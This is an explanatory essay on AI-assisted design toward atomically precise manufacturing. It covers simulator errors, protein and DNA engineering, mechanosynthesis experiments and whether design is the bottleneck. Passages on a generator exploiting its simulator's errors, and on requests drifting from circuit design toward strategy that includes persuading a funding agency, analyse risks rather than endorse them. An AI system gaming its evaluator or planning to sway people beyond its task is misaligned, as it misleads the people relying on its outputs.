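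Drexler answers that simulations of stiff, densely bonded structures are unusually reliable. Small errors in the energy formula barely affect these structures, and they cannot fold into many alternative shapes as proteins can. Rintamaki finds this reasonable. The argument holds well for the arm's typical error, which grows by only 12 percent if the true stiffness is 8 N/m instead of the simulated 10 N/m.

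But misses happen in the far tail of the bell curve, where small changes matter much more. At 8 N/m the arm would miss about twice in 100 million placements, roughly 50 times the predicted rate, and would fail the chemist's test. A safety margin solves this particular problem. If the simulator reported 20 N/m and the true stiffness were 16, the arm would still pass easily.

The structures that are easiest to simulate are also among the hardest to make. Drexler writes that, with present technology, researchers must choose between studying devices suited to laboratory development and devices suited to reliable modelling. This is awkward for an APM program because its first machines would probably use proteins and other flexible molecules, for which simulated scores are less reliable.

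A simulation can also leave out the reactions themselves, because many force fields fix the list of bonds before the run begins. In such a simulation, the molecule can drift over the wrong site without bonding to it, and its reactive end can never attack the arm that holds it. In the example, the 0.125-nanometre rule stands in for all of this chemistry. Looking for side reactions takes quantum calculations on the atoms around the tip. Drexler argues that these calculations become much more reliable when the machine restricts how the molecules can move and the designer chooses well-understood reactions.

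The chemist's test also ignored the molecular tool at the end of the arm, which bends too. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler estimated a sideways stiffness of about 6 N/m for the tip of one long, thin tool that removes hydrogen atoms. An arm of 10 N/m and a tool of 6 N/m behave like two springs in a row, with a combined stiffness of 3.75 N/m. This raises the failure rate from 4 in 10 billion to about 8 in 100,000, so the evaluator would have scored the arm correctly but passed a machine that does not work. Drexler also proposed a braced tool with an estimated stiffness of 65 N/m, which would lower the rate to about 5 in a billion.

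Rintamaki thinks friction is a more serious worry than positional error. He also objects that Drexler's simple model of two sliding surfaces neglects how they deform. An evaluator that scores only placement would miss both problems. His conclusion about computer models of these machines is that "in the end, you have to run the experiments."

People can already try a simple version of this design loop by acting as the generator themselves. MSEP Foundation's *MSEP.one Launch Announcement* (2025) introduced a free program, conceived by Drexler, in which users design and simulate nanodevices. Virtual motors supply power, and anchors and springs limit motion.

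In *MSEP*, his essay on the software's launch, Drexler warns that beginners can easily build structures that "silently violate the conditions for model validity". The first version of the software includes some basic checks, but it lets users place atoms anywhere, whereas a real factory would have to build each structure through a sequence of guided reactions. An AI generator could make the same mistakes thousands of times faster than a beginner.

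A generator can exploit a simulator's errors without being designed to. Suppose it produces 10,000 different arms that all have a true stiffness of 8 N/m, and the simulator's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The highest estimate will typically be about 11 N/m, and the system will choose that arm only because its stiffness was overestimated the most. Its predicted failure rate will be about 5 in 100 billion, roughly 400 times lower than the real one. A longer search makes this worse because it turns up larger errors.

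Consistent errors in a simulator are more dangerous than random ones. If the simulator overestimates the strength of one kind of strained bond, a generator trained on its scores will fill its designs with that bond, and rerunning the simulation will not reveal the error.

Rescoring the best candidates with a slower, more accurate method helps with both kinds of error, provided the second method does not share the first one's flaws. In the example with 10,000 arms, a fresh estimate would probably be near 8 N/m, and the arm would fail. Flaws that all the available methods share will show up only in experiments. In Drexler's 2019 design, experience with finished products feeds back into later designs, but no such experience exists for machines that no one can build yet.

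### From circuit design to strategy

Drexler concedes that a system could follow his 2015 plan exactly and still pose unacceptable risks, because means-ends analysis, or working out what steps would lead to a goal, spans a continuum from circuit design to strategy. Better simulation would not remove this problem.

The chemist's request could move along this continuum in small steps. At first, the request covers only the arrangement of atoms in an arm. The chemist might then ask for an arm that an existing laboratory could make, so the candidates would include reactions and equipment. Next, the chemist might want a working arm within two years at the lowest cost, which would add suppliers, staff and schedules to the candidates. Finally, the chemist might ask for whatever would get the arm built, and a candidate could include a way to win over a funding agency.

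The same arrangement of generator, simulator, evaluator and catalogue could handle all four requests. The goal in the specification and the part of the world that the simulator represents would change with each request. A design can get credit for persuading people if the simulator models people, but not if it contains only atoms. Limits on specifications and simulations, rather than the division into specialists, therefore keep the system at the circuit-design end. Users could loosen those limits through a series of requests that each seem reasonable.

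Drexler does not say where along the continuum the danger begins. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the 2015 report, called the range of safe applications an open question in its announcement.

Drexler's 2019 report offers a partial test by describing design as the use of limited means to reach ends that are limited in space, time and value. The chemist's first request clearly fits this description, and the last does not, because it sets no limit on the means. The request for an arm within two years is harder to classify because it has a deadline and a definite product, but carrying it out would require making plans about other people.

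## What steps lead from designed proteins to productive nanosystems?

A design service could propose a stiff molecular arm today, but no laboratory has the tools to build one. Drexler has always suggested solving this problem by starting with the molecular machines in living cells and using each generation of machines to build the next.

His path has four steps. Researchers design proteins and DNA strands that assemble themselves into useful structures. They combine these structures into devices that work in solution and position reactive molecules. Those devices build machinery from stiffer materials, and arrays of that machinery make large products. Other researchers have instead used a scanning-probe microscope to do the positioning from the start.

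### The 1981 paper and the 2007 roadmap

*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) first proposed the path when chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, so designing a new one looked hopeless. Drexler argued that engineers have an easier task than scientists, who want to explain every natural protein even though evolution does not favour proteins that fold predictably. Engineers only need to find some that do. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

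Drexler then matched the parts of ordinary machines to molecules. Bacteria swim with a rotary motor, the muscle protein myosin pulls in a straight line, and a single chemical bond can serve as a bearing that carries about a billionth of a newton. With such parts, engineers could build devices that hold reactive molecules and position them precisely. Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so he wanted to use them to build a second generation of machines from compact structures with strong bonds in three dimensions. They could work at low pressure and extreme temperatures.

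According to Drexler, anyone who denies that this is feasible must defend one of three claims: that protein design will never work, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. The success of protein design has disproved the first claim, and the machinery inside cells is strong evidence against the second. The third is still open. Drexler argued against it by analogy with organic chemistry, which already makes many rigid structures, but he did not work out a particular machine or reaction.

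The roadmap by Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute set out a schedule for the idea. It gives dates as intervals, which the table below counts from 2007.

| Stage | Projected years | Main methods | Atoms in a typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2007 | Microscope tips, protein engineering, DNA design | 10² (tips), 10³ (proteins), 10⁶ (DNA) |
| Next generation | 2009–2017 | Self-assembled composites of DNA, protein and other parts; arrays of tips | 10⁷ (composites) |
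| Level 1 | 2012–2022 | Artificial machines that build polymers; arrays of tips | 10⁸ (polymers) |
| Level 2 | 2017–2032 | Nanoscale machines that build solids | 10⁹ |
| Level 3 | 2022–2037 | Arrays of such machines | 10¹⁰ |
| Level 3+ | 2022–2037 or later | Larger arrays | 10²⁶, about a kilogram |

In the roadmap, the biological and microscope routes develop in parallel until they converge at Level 2. The dates for the later levels deserve little weight. Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute concede that these advances "remain speculative in their specifics" and that one can conclude little about their timing or cost without concrete designs.

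### Proteins and DNA that assemble themselves

Laboratories can already make designed proteins. To produce a new one, researchers order its gene and put it into bacteria, whose ribosomes build the protein. The designer has to find a sequence of amino acids that folds into the intended shape. If the protein will be part of a machine, its surface must also bind to the neighbouring parts.

Enzymes are a good test because they already do one job that APM requires, holding molecules in the right position to react. Early designers drew an ideal active site, the small group of amino acids that does the chemistry, and then searched known proteins for one that could hold it. The review *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks* explains that the resulting enzymes were weak and needed extensive improvement through mutation and selection in the laboratory. AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold then let designers check a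 protein's likely shape before making it. In 2024, RoseTTAFold All-Atom extended these predictions to proteins combined with DNA and small molecules.

Newer programs generate a protein around the active site. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* describes one, Riff-Diff, which combines machine learning with atomic-level modelling. The researchers used it to design enzymes for two very different reactions, breaking a carbon-carbon bond and forming one. Some of the designs were about as active as enzymes evolved in the laboratory, and they strongly favoured one of the possible mirror-image products. The researchers also determined the structures of six designs, and the active sites matched the plans with near-atomic precision.

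The review *Protein design and RNA design* describes how Lauko and colleagues designed serine hydrolases, enzymes that use three cooperating amino acids to split molecules with water in several stages. They generated the proteins with a program called RFdiffusion and used another, PLACER, to check whether the active site would stay properly arranged throughout the reaction. The resulting enzymes worked and had new folds. This kind of check matters for molecular machines because a moving part must take several shapes in the right order, and a score for one fixed shape would miss most of its failures.

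In these projects, people chose the reactions and the catalytic arrangements, while the software proposed proteins that could hold them. *Replicating PET Hydrolytic Activity by Positioning Active Sites* shows the same division of work in more detail. The researchers wanted smaller enzymes to break down PET, the plastic in drink bottles. They took the active site of a known enzyme, had an AI program generate new proteins around it, and set the physical and chemical criteria for screening them. They tested the proteins that passed in bacteria and used the software to partly redesign the ones that failed. They obtained three new enzymes but could produce only one efficiently.

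A protein's shape is one of the clearest specifications in molecular engineering, because software can compare each atom's predicted position with the intended one. Its performance is harder to score. According to *Applications and limitations of AI tools in enzyme design*, a designer has to get the protein's stability, motion, active site and binding to the target molecule right at the same time, and many designs that look stable on a computer still fail in the laboratory. An enzyme is also only a single part, and good scores for individual parts don't guarantee that the many parts of a machine will fit together and move without jamming.

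DNA makes it easier to fit parts together. In 1981, Drexler suggested that if protein design proved intractable, engineers could use another polymer that coils more predictably. DNA suits this role because complementary bases bind to each other, so a designer can specify a joint by writing two matching sequences. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, report that a typical flat DNA origami structure has about 200 points where a designer can attach a chosen component, in an area of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. One small batch contains around a trillion copies of the structure.

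Those attachment points are nearly 7 nanometres apart on average, far too coarse a spacing for placing small molecules on a surface. Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute therefore proposed using DNA as the frame, designed proteins as precise connectors, and other materials for jobs that neither does well. DNA cost at least a million dollars per kilogram in 2007, and the institutes hoped to bring this down to a few dollars.

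DNA structures can also move. According to Shvydun and colleagues, researchers have made DNA gears and rotors, as well as structures that change shape in response to light, acidity or temperature. A common method is to add a DNA strand that displaces another, which makes the structure fold or unfold. A person still triggers each movement by adding the strand or changing the conditions.

### A printer that works in solution

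In 2015, Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he would begin with a molecular "3D printer" that assembles itself and works in solution. Light-controlled stepper motors would move its working head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) describes two ways the head could build something. It could pick up a building block from the solution and hold it where it should bond, or it could activate a chosen site on the product so that a block drifting past attaches there by itself. In both cases, the instructions come from outside the blocks, so their structure does not need to encode where they go, as it does in self-assembly, and one type of block can be used in many places.

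Each block would be about a nanometre across and contain a few hundred atoms, which would make it much easier for a soft machine to place. In the chemist's example, the slender arm reached the wrong site 2.6 percent of the time. If the sites were one nanometre apart instead of 0.25 nanometres, heat would carry the same arm to the wrong one only about 4 times in 10¹⁵ attempts. Drexler accepts that the printer would not be stiff enough to position small molecules.

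The printer would consist of proteins, DNA and other molecules that chemists can already synthesise. Designers would need a frame, motors, a working head and a set of blocks. At a workshop that Marblestone and Drexler helped to organise, William Shih of Harvard described DNA frames of about the right size, 100 nanometres. Christian Schafmeister of Temple University presented spiroligomers, molecules made of linked rings that hold their shape without having to fold.

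Many of these parts can have clear specifications, such as the length of a motor's step or the shape of a block. The chemistry of the blocks is more delicate, because they must not bond to one another in solution but must bond reliably when the head positions them correctly. The complete printer is even harder to evaluate, since its accuracy depends on how the frame bends, whether the motors skip steps, and how the head behaves as blocks collide with it.

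To deal with this, Marblestone and Drexler suggested an overall design with "functional slots", each of which several different devices could fill. If one laboratory's motor failed, another's might work. People would choose and specify the slots, and the laboratories would have to make the parts work together.

Marblestone estimated that substantial progress would cost about $50 million over five years. Drexler thought that three to six research groups could develop an effective prototype for $10–20 million a year over three to five years. These sums are modest for a new manufacturing technology, but the workshop exposed a problem with funding. Most participants thought that conventional methods, such as direct self-assembly, could do anything useful that the first printer could. They came to see the printer mainly as a milestone that would generate interest in the field.

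Researchers have shown several of the printer's functions separately. Enzymes hold reacting molecules in position, ribosomes follow a program, and DNA rotors are artificial parts that move. But in September 2016, more than four years into the roadmap's ten-year window for Level 1, the complete printer was still a proposal.

### Machinery made from stiffer materials

In the third step, protein or DNA devices would build working machinery from a substantially stiffer material. This is the first step that nobody has demonstrated experimentally.

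Stiffness is part of the reason. Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute compare the rigidity of proteins to that of epoxy and polycarbonate, which are around 400 times less stiff than diamond. If the chemist's successful arm, at 10 newtons per metre, were made of diamond, a protein arm of the same shape would have a stiffness of only about 0.025 newtons per metre. Heat would typically move its tip by 0.4 nanometres, which is more than the distance between the two sites.

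Enzymes show a possible way around this. An enzyme grips its target in a close-fitting pocket, so only the atoms around the reaction have to stay in place, and the rest of the protein can be soft. A protein device might similarly clamp onto the workpiece right beside the site where it adds material. The precise active sites of the Riff-Diff enzymes suggest that AI could help design such pockets. But a pocket fits one local arrangement of atoms, and a growing machine part has many, so a builder might need a large set of interchangeable heads.

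In Open Philanthropy's notes, Drexler describes a gradual change from soft structures such as protein, which are easier to make, to hard ones such as diamond, which are easier to design. He would use solvents for as long as possible, because random motion in a liquid delivers molecules and turns them in every direction without the machine having to move them. An intermediate machine could control a molecule's position and leave its orientation to chance. Later machines would take over more of the work until the solvent was no longer necessary. Drexler acknowledges that he has not written much about this transition.

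This leaves the path least defined in the middle, where materials may be hard both to design and to make. Design tools also have less training data there. Proteins can be made stiffer or extended with amino acids that ordinary proteins don't contain. *Applications and limitations of AI tools in enzyme design* describes RareFold, an AI system that can predict structures containing 29 such amino acids, and calls this a great advance. But it adds that training data are scarce and that the force fields used in simulations do not cover many of these amino acids.

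A service could score a proposed second-generation part for stiffness and stability, perhaps quite reliably. But the first-generation devices must also be able to build the part, and no one can score that properly until those devices exist and researchers have measured which reactions they can carry out and how often they fail. The specification for each generation therefore depends on experiments with the one before.

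Errors need not stop the process if a machine can inspect its work. Drexler pointed out that the final error rate is then roughly the original rate multiplied by the share of errors that inspection misses. If one part in 1,000 is faulty and inspection misses one fault in 1,000, about one part in a million will have an undetected fault. Some cells copy DNA with only about one error in 10¹¹ letters. But correcting errors requires a way to reject or repair faulty parts, which an irreversible reaction on a half-built machine may not allow.

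### Building with a microscope

The scanning-probe route starts with hard crystals instead of soft materials and uses a laboratory microscope to position the reacting molecules. In the 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler said he knew of no promising way to reach APM by this route, because the individual reactions were unreliable, a useful object would need a long series of them, and any mistake would be permanent. He also could not see how to build a three-dimensional mechanical device this way, or how to run many tips at once when each needs large equipment to control it.

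Work by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has weakened some of these objections. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope images a flat surface with a sharp metal tip, but nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's reversed setup, in which a flat silicon chip takes the place of the tip and is imaged by molecules standing on the opposite surface. The same molecules serve as tools for building on the chip. Chemists make each type of molecule to one design, so the working end has a known structure.

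In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these tools to place pairs of carbon atoms on a hydrogen-coated silicon chip. The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip with electrical pulses, leaving two reactive spots. They then removed the protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, lined the molecule up with the spots and switched off the voltage. They moved the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres and took a new image after each step. Once the carbon pair had bonded to the silicon, pulling the surfaces apart broke its bond to the tool. Movement supplied the energy for the reaction, so this is mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense.

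The team placed single pairs in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. It also arranged nine pairs, 18 carbon atoms in all, in an X. The researchers then attached new pairs to ones already on the surface, forming chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side required four successful transfers in a row. The success rates for these steps were 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, which gives the full sequence about a 70 percent chance of working. The finished chains lasted for days at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

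A second team at the company removed atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) began with the tool that Cowie's team used, but on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon pair behind in 107 of 197 attempts, but in many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The calculated strengths of the two competing bonds were within 1 percent of each other, so it was hard to predict which would break. The researchers replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon to strengthen its bond to the carbon pair, and also shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

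This is a good example of design to a clear specification, since a designer can calculate bond strengths before making a molecule. The two studies also show the limits of scoring a tool on its own. The same germanium tool delivered carbon about half the time on bare silicon but 93 percent of the time on a prepared site. Cowie and colleagues conclude that control depends as much on preparing the site as on choosing the tool. The company's researchers chose the targets, designed the tools and worked out the order of steps, using quantum calculations to examine how the reactions might proceed.

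These results largely answer Drexler's complaint that individual reactions are unreliable, at least for a few reactions at very low temperatures. They also provide a first answer to his worry about permanent mistakes. The tool sometimes knocked loose a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface, but Blue and colleagues could remove it with another operation.

Long sequences of placements are still out of reach. If each placement succeeds 93 percent of the time, 100 in a row would succeed only about once in 1,400 tries. Even 100 successes out of 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, whereas Drexler wanted no more than one error in 100 million for a minimal assembler. Each carbon transfer also uses up a tool molecule, so the operator has to move to a new one.

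AI has entered this field through a simpler task, sliding molecules across a surface without forming the strong bonds that a machine part would need. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had used a microscope tip to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. The underlying study, *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025), later appeared in *ACS Nano*. The arrangement was meant to make electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, and measurements confirmed that they did.

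Several narrow tools share the work. An image-recognition program finds the molecules, a matching algorithm assigns each one to a target, and another program plans its path. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, chooses only the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip. If a molecule starts at a distance *d*₀ from its target and ends at a distance *d*, the agent receives

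reward = 10 × (1 − *d*/*d*₀)

or 100 if the molecule ends up close enough to count as a success. In an early test structure, "close enough" meant within 0.3 nanometres, slightly more than the spacing between copper atoms. That is a very clear specification, though a loose one by the standards of mechanosynthesis.

People did everything outside this loop. They chose the lattice, wrote the reward, connected the programs, and built one unit of the pattern by hand to correct the microscope's scale. When the tip changed shape and molecules began moving the wrong way, an operator repaired the tip. AZoNano opens by describing more than 25 hours of work without a human operator, but later says that someone must occasionally repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues call the system semi-automated.

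The lattice took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, an average of 24 attempts and 40 minutes for each molecule in the finished pattern. A single attempt took about a minute. The learning agent did better than random settings and needed fewer attempts per molecule as it gained experience.

The "nanofabricator" in the news in August 2026 is a different kind of machine. Dexter (2026), in *Будущее уже наступило?* ("Is the future already here?"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the Nanofabricator Pro from the Danish company Atlant 3D. The machine uses a process called Direct Atomic Layer Processing and is meant for making and testing materials for chips and quantum devices. The headline presents it as a machine with which AI can assemble matter one atom at a time, but atomic-layer methods generally control film thickness very finely without putting each atom in a chosen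 place.

Dexter cites no scientific paper and gives no figures for speed, precision or reliability. The company plans to add built-in measurements and eventually a closed loop, in which AI proposes a material, the machine makes it, and the AI uses the results to propose the next one. For now, the announcement is evidence of commercial interest in linking AI to fabrication, but not of progress toward productive nanosystems.

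### Arrays that make large products

Both routes need enormous numbers of machines working in parallel, and self-assembly has a clear advantage in producing them. Open Philanthropy's 2016 notes estimate that a few milligrams of parts could form around a trillion molecular printers, all responding to the same signals. If each printer placed one 300-atom block per second, they would still need about 5,000 years to assemble a kilogram of carbon-based material. The first printers would therefore be useful mainly for making small quantities of parts for better machines.

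Stiffer machines could work much faster. Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute expect mechanisms about 100 nanometres across to run at thousands to millions of cycles per second and process their own mass in a day or less. A solid cube of that size contains roughly 100 million atoms. Placing them one at a time would take about 28 hours at a thousand operations per second, and under two minutes at a million. At the Oak Ridge system's average pace, 100 million placements would take about 7,700 years.

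The roadmap proposes speeding up the microscope route by building many tips into small chips with their own motors and position sensors. This could help with products that are valuable in tiny amounts, such as sensors or parts for quantum computers. The route would still be far from making ordinary goods, and the roadmap suggests that the route's most important contribution may be making precise components for the first productive nanosystems.

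No existing machinery can make the arrays, so the third step would have to supply that machinery. Designers would then have to work out how to deliver power, raw materials and control signals to each device, remove the heat, and pass finished pieces to larger machines. They can easily specify the output of such a factory, for example as a kilogram of product per hour with a given number of faults. But they would need the speed, error rate and energy use of devices that nobody has built to score a design against that specification.

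## Is design what holds nanotechnology back?

The first premise of the case for an APM program built on AI tools is that design is the main limit on progress. The main limit could instead be making and testing the parts, or funding.

### Forty years of protein design

Drexler is right that the difficulty of protein design held up his 1981 plan for decades. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones said that researchers could increasingly build with DNA, but not yet with proteins. Deep learning has since changed that, and researchers are quick to adopt new tools. MIT EECS's *MIT scientists debut a generative AI model that could create molecules* reports that more than 300 people came to a seminar on BoltzGen, a model that generates molecules, four days after its official release in October 2025.

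DNA offers a test of whether design was the only obstacle. Designing with DNA has been fairly easy since DNA origami appeared in 2006, but nobody has used it to build a molecular printer in the 20 years since. Drexler could reply that DNA makes a good frame but a poor working head, so the printer still had to wait for better proteins. He could also point out that no one paid for a serious attempt. Both replies are reasonable, but with the second he would be conceding that something besides design was missing.

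In the clearest recent advance in mechanosynthesis, CBN Nano Technologies used a microscope and small synthetic molecules to place carbon pairs on silicon, so this advance did not come from protein design either.

### Will design be the bottleneck again?

In January 2015, Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft systems are difficult to design but fairly simple to make, while hard systems are simple to design but cannot yet be made. Nine years later, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he predicted that design would again be the bottleneck in the later stages, which move toward hard materials.

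His essay *MSEP* suggests a way to reconcile these statements. Chemists can't make densely bonded machine parts because they lack machines to guide the reactions, and someone has to design those machines. If nobody can build those machines either, someone has to design the machines needed to build them. The chain eventually reaches proteins, which laboratories can already make. Whenever something can't be built, it is therefore because a design is missing one step earlier, which is why Drexler can write that "at every stage, design is the central challenge".

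This is a good argument, but it uses the word "design" too broadly, to cover most of engineering. Each generation of machines needs measurements from the previous one, and a faster design tool can't supply those measurements unless simulations become accurate enough to replace them.

Drexler has stronger evidence at the level of whole systems. Foresight Institute (2023) reported that specialists at a workshop that year were still shortlisting basic architectures, including a molecular 3D printer, a "molecular breadboard", molecular building bricks, assembly by microscope, and mixtures of self-assembly and positioning. Forty-two years after the 1981 paper, the field had no agreed design for its first machine. But choosing among such different approaches requires judging which experiments are likely to work, which is not a well-specified subtask of the kind that a protein-design program solves.

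### Designing machines that no one can build

MSEP, the Molecular Systems Engineering Platform, is Drexler's practical contribution to the design problem. He helped support and steer the project, which also received money from the Astera Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. The software's physics engines are plug-ins, so developers can add better ones. They plan to add quantum chemistry, which could model reactions, and simulations that represent large machines without modeling every atom.

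Drexler argues that machines no one can yet build are worth designing because AI will eventually remove the barriers to building them, and people need concrete examples to understand what will then be possible. Foresight Institute's *2024 Molecular Systems Engineering Platform Launch with Eric Drexler* (2024) adds the nearer-term aim of making research directions clearer. In *MSEP.one* (2025), the MSEP Foundation says it expects users to share their creations with other molecular engineers.

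Shared designs could grow into a library of simulated parts. If enough of those parts were compatible, engineers could use them to design a complete factory in detail. That design might persuade skeptics that such a factory is credible, and it would let other people look for specific mistakes.

MSEP would do less to speed up construction. Drexler compares the situation to seeing the slopes of distant mountains without having a map of the land nearby. The mountains are the stiff machines that he already considered simple to design in 2015, and MSEP is best suited to these. The unmapped land is the intermediate machines. If engineers finish a factory design years before anyone can build it, design will not be what delays construction.

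### The trouble with making things

Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who works with scanning-probe microscopes, thinks most of the difficulty is in laboratory work. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he listed five continuing obstacles: building larger objects, producing them quickly in quantity, correcting errors, seeing what has been built, and mastering surface chemistry. He thought that, optimistically, microscopes might be able to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, and that advanced APM was extremely unlikely before then.

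One of his complaints was that researchers knew too little about the chemistry at the end of the microscope's tip and couldn't restore it after a change. CBN Nano Technologies has since made progress on this, partly by designing its own tool molecules, which helps Drexler's case. But the company also needed its reversed microscope and hundreds of trials.

Drexler's own plan for a molecular printer allowed for many laboratory failures. In 2016, he and Adam Marblestone, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Open Philanthropy that several laboratories should work on each technical challenge, because any one laboratory's approach had a considerable chance of failing. They attributed this risk to the inherent difficulty of biomolecular research.

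Suppose a printer has six essential parts, one laboratory works on each part, and each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of failing. The chance that all six attempts succeed is only 1.6 percent. With three laboratories per part, the chance of getting at least one working version of every part rises to 45 percent. If better design tools also cut the failure rate of each attempt to 20 percent, that chance rises to 95 percent with the same 18 attempts.

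Design tools can therefore save laboratory work as well as design work, which is probably the best argument for the first premise. How much they save depends on why designs fail. A better tool helps more when a protein folds badly than when parts that work separately jam together, because nobody has data from complete machines to train it on.

A good design may also fail to find users. Christian Schafmeister argues that his rigid spiroligomers could be very precise catalysts, better than the irregular particles that industry typically uses. When Marblestone and Drexler spoke to Open Philanthropy, other catalysis researchers had not been very receptive, and Schafmeister was struggling to fund some of the work, even though catalysts have much nearer-term uses than a nanofactory.

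### Money and organisation

Before AI transformed protein design, Drexler gave other reasons for the slow progress. According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, he thought a lack of agreement about feasibility and development paths was stalling the field. He also said the work would need a style of systems engineering that small specialist laboratories do not have. He thought a well-organised and properly focused effort could produce nanofactories within ten years, although he did not expect them that soon.

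The review found no focused research effort on APM. The US government's 2015 budget provided more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology. Drexler later estimated that a printer program would cost $10–20 million a year, about 1 percent of that budget. The money existed, but the people who controlled it had other priorities.

Marblestone points to incentives. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), he said that scientists have reasons to pursue short-term, publishable results, and that biomolecular fields reward new science more than engineering. He also thought researchers still lacked the basic tools and knowledge for molecular manufacturing in 2003, when the US was setting up its national program.

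Jones disagrees that a lack of funding was the main problem. He estimates that investors and governments have spent around £1 billion on scanning tunnelling microscopy, and he thinks progress has been slow because the science is hard. In his account, early work on moving atoms attracted money, but funding fell when the hoped-for advances did not follow. He accepts that short-term pressures hurt ambitious projects, since even patient investors generally want a return within five years.

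Yet Jones would also give theory and design a large role. With £100 million, he would first hire a leading theorist to develop better models of how to make molecular machines, and then chemists to find ways to power them. He and Drexler therefore disagree partly about what kind of thinking is missing. Jones wants to understand how soft machines work amid constant random motion, whereas Drexler thinks engineers understand enough physics to start designing.

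AI design tools could ease the funding problem by making early projects cheaper and more likely to work. But the tools will not by themselves give anyone a reason to buy the first molecular printer, because its products would be no better than what conventional methods can make.

### How much faster would the whole project go?

Suppose a project takes ten years, and each stage has to finish before the next begins. Design takes four years, or 40 percent of the time. Making and testing parts takes four and a half years, and decisions, funding and coordination take the remaining year and a half. These figures are assumptions for illustration.

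If AI makes design 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks. The other six years stay the same, so the project takes 6.04 years and goes only about 1.7 times faster. Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law. If design takes a share *f* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If design takes 40 percent of the original time (*f* = 0.4), even instant design would give a speed-up of only 1.67. If AI made design 100 times faster (*k* = 100) and nothing else changed, a tenfold overall speed-up would require design to take about 91 percent of the original time. Anyone who expects AI design tools to transform the pace of APM without changes elsewhere must believe that design's share is close to that.

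The table shows what else would have to change, with times in years.

| What gets faster | Design | Laboratory work | Decisions, funding and coordination | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Design, 100 times | 0.04 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.04 | 1.7 |
| Design, 100 times; laboratory, 4.2 times | 0.04 | 1.07 | 1.5 | 2.61 | 3.8 |
| Design, 100 times; laboratory, 10 times | 0.04 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.99 | 5.0 |
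| Design, 100 times; laboratory, 10 times; the rest, 3 times | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 10.1 |

A tenfold gain requires everything outside design to go about six times faster on average. If decisions, funding and coordination still take a year and a half, no improvement in design or laboratory work can achieve that gain.

The calculation understates the benefit of design tools because it assumes that better designs leave the amount of laboratory work unchanged. If better designs halved the number of rounds of making and testing, laboratory work would fall to 2.25 years and the overall speed-up would rise from 1.7 to 2.6. The calculation also overstates the benefit in another way, because researchers often discover in the laboratory that they have to change the specification and start again.

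### Automated laboratories

The figure of 4.2 in the table is the 168 hours in a week divided by the 40 or so that a full-time researcher works. If experiments currently advance only while someone is at the bench, a laboratory that runs day and night could do 4.2 times as much without speeding up any step. Many steps, such as growing bacteria to make a protein, already continue overnight, so the real gain from longer hours would be smaller. Larger gains require shorter steps, fewer failures or more experiments at once.

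Robots have been able to carry out some chemistry for years. In a system that MIT News described in 2019, AI software suggests how to synthesise a molecule, expert chemists review the suggestion and turn it into a detailed recipe, and a robotic platform assembles the equipment and performs the reactions. The chemists contribute practical laboratory skill. They may know from experience that a reaction is unreliable or that a solid will clog a tube, even if no published procedure mentions it.

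The automated microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory depends on similar help. Its 25-hour run was as long as three working days for one person, which is an advantage in a job where most attempts fail. But people still had to repair the tip, and microscope operators learn through practice how to recognise and fix a bad one. The system also only slides molecules, so it can't be used to test whether automation would speed up mechanosynthesis.

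Automation helps most when researchers repeat the same operation many times and can measure the result with an instrument, as when they test thousands of variants of one enzyme. It is poorly suited to building the first working printer, because every failure may have a different cause and require new equipment to diagnose. Several laboratories working in parallel can test competing versions of one part, but engineers cannot take measurements from a machine that has not been built yet.

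### The bypass principle

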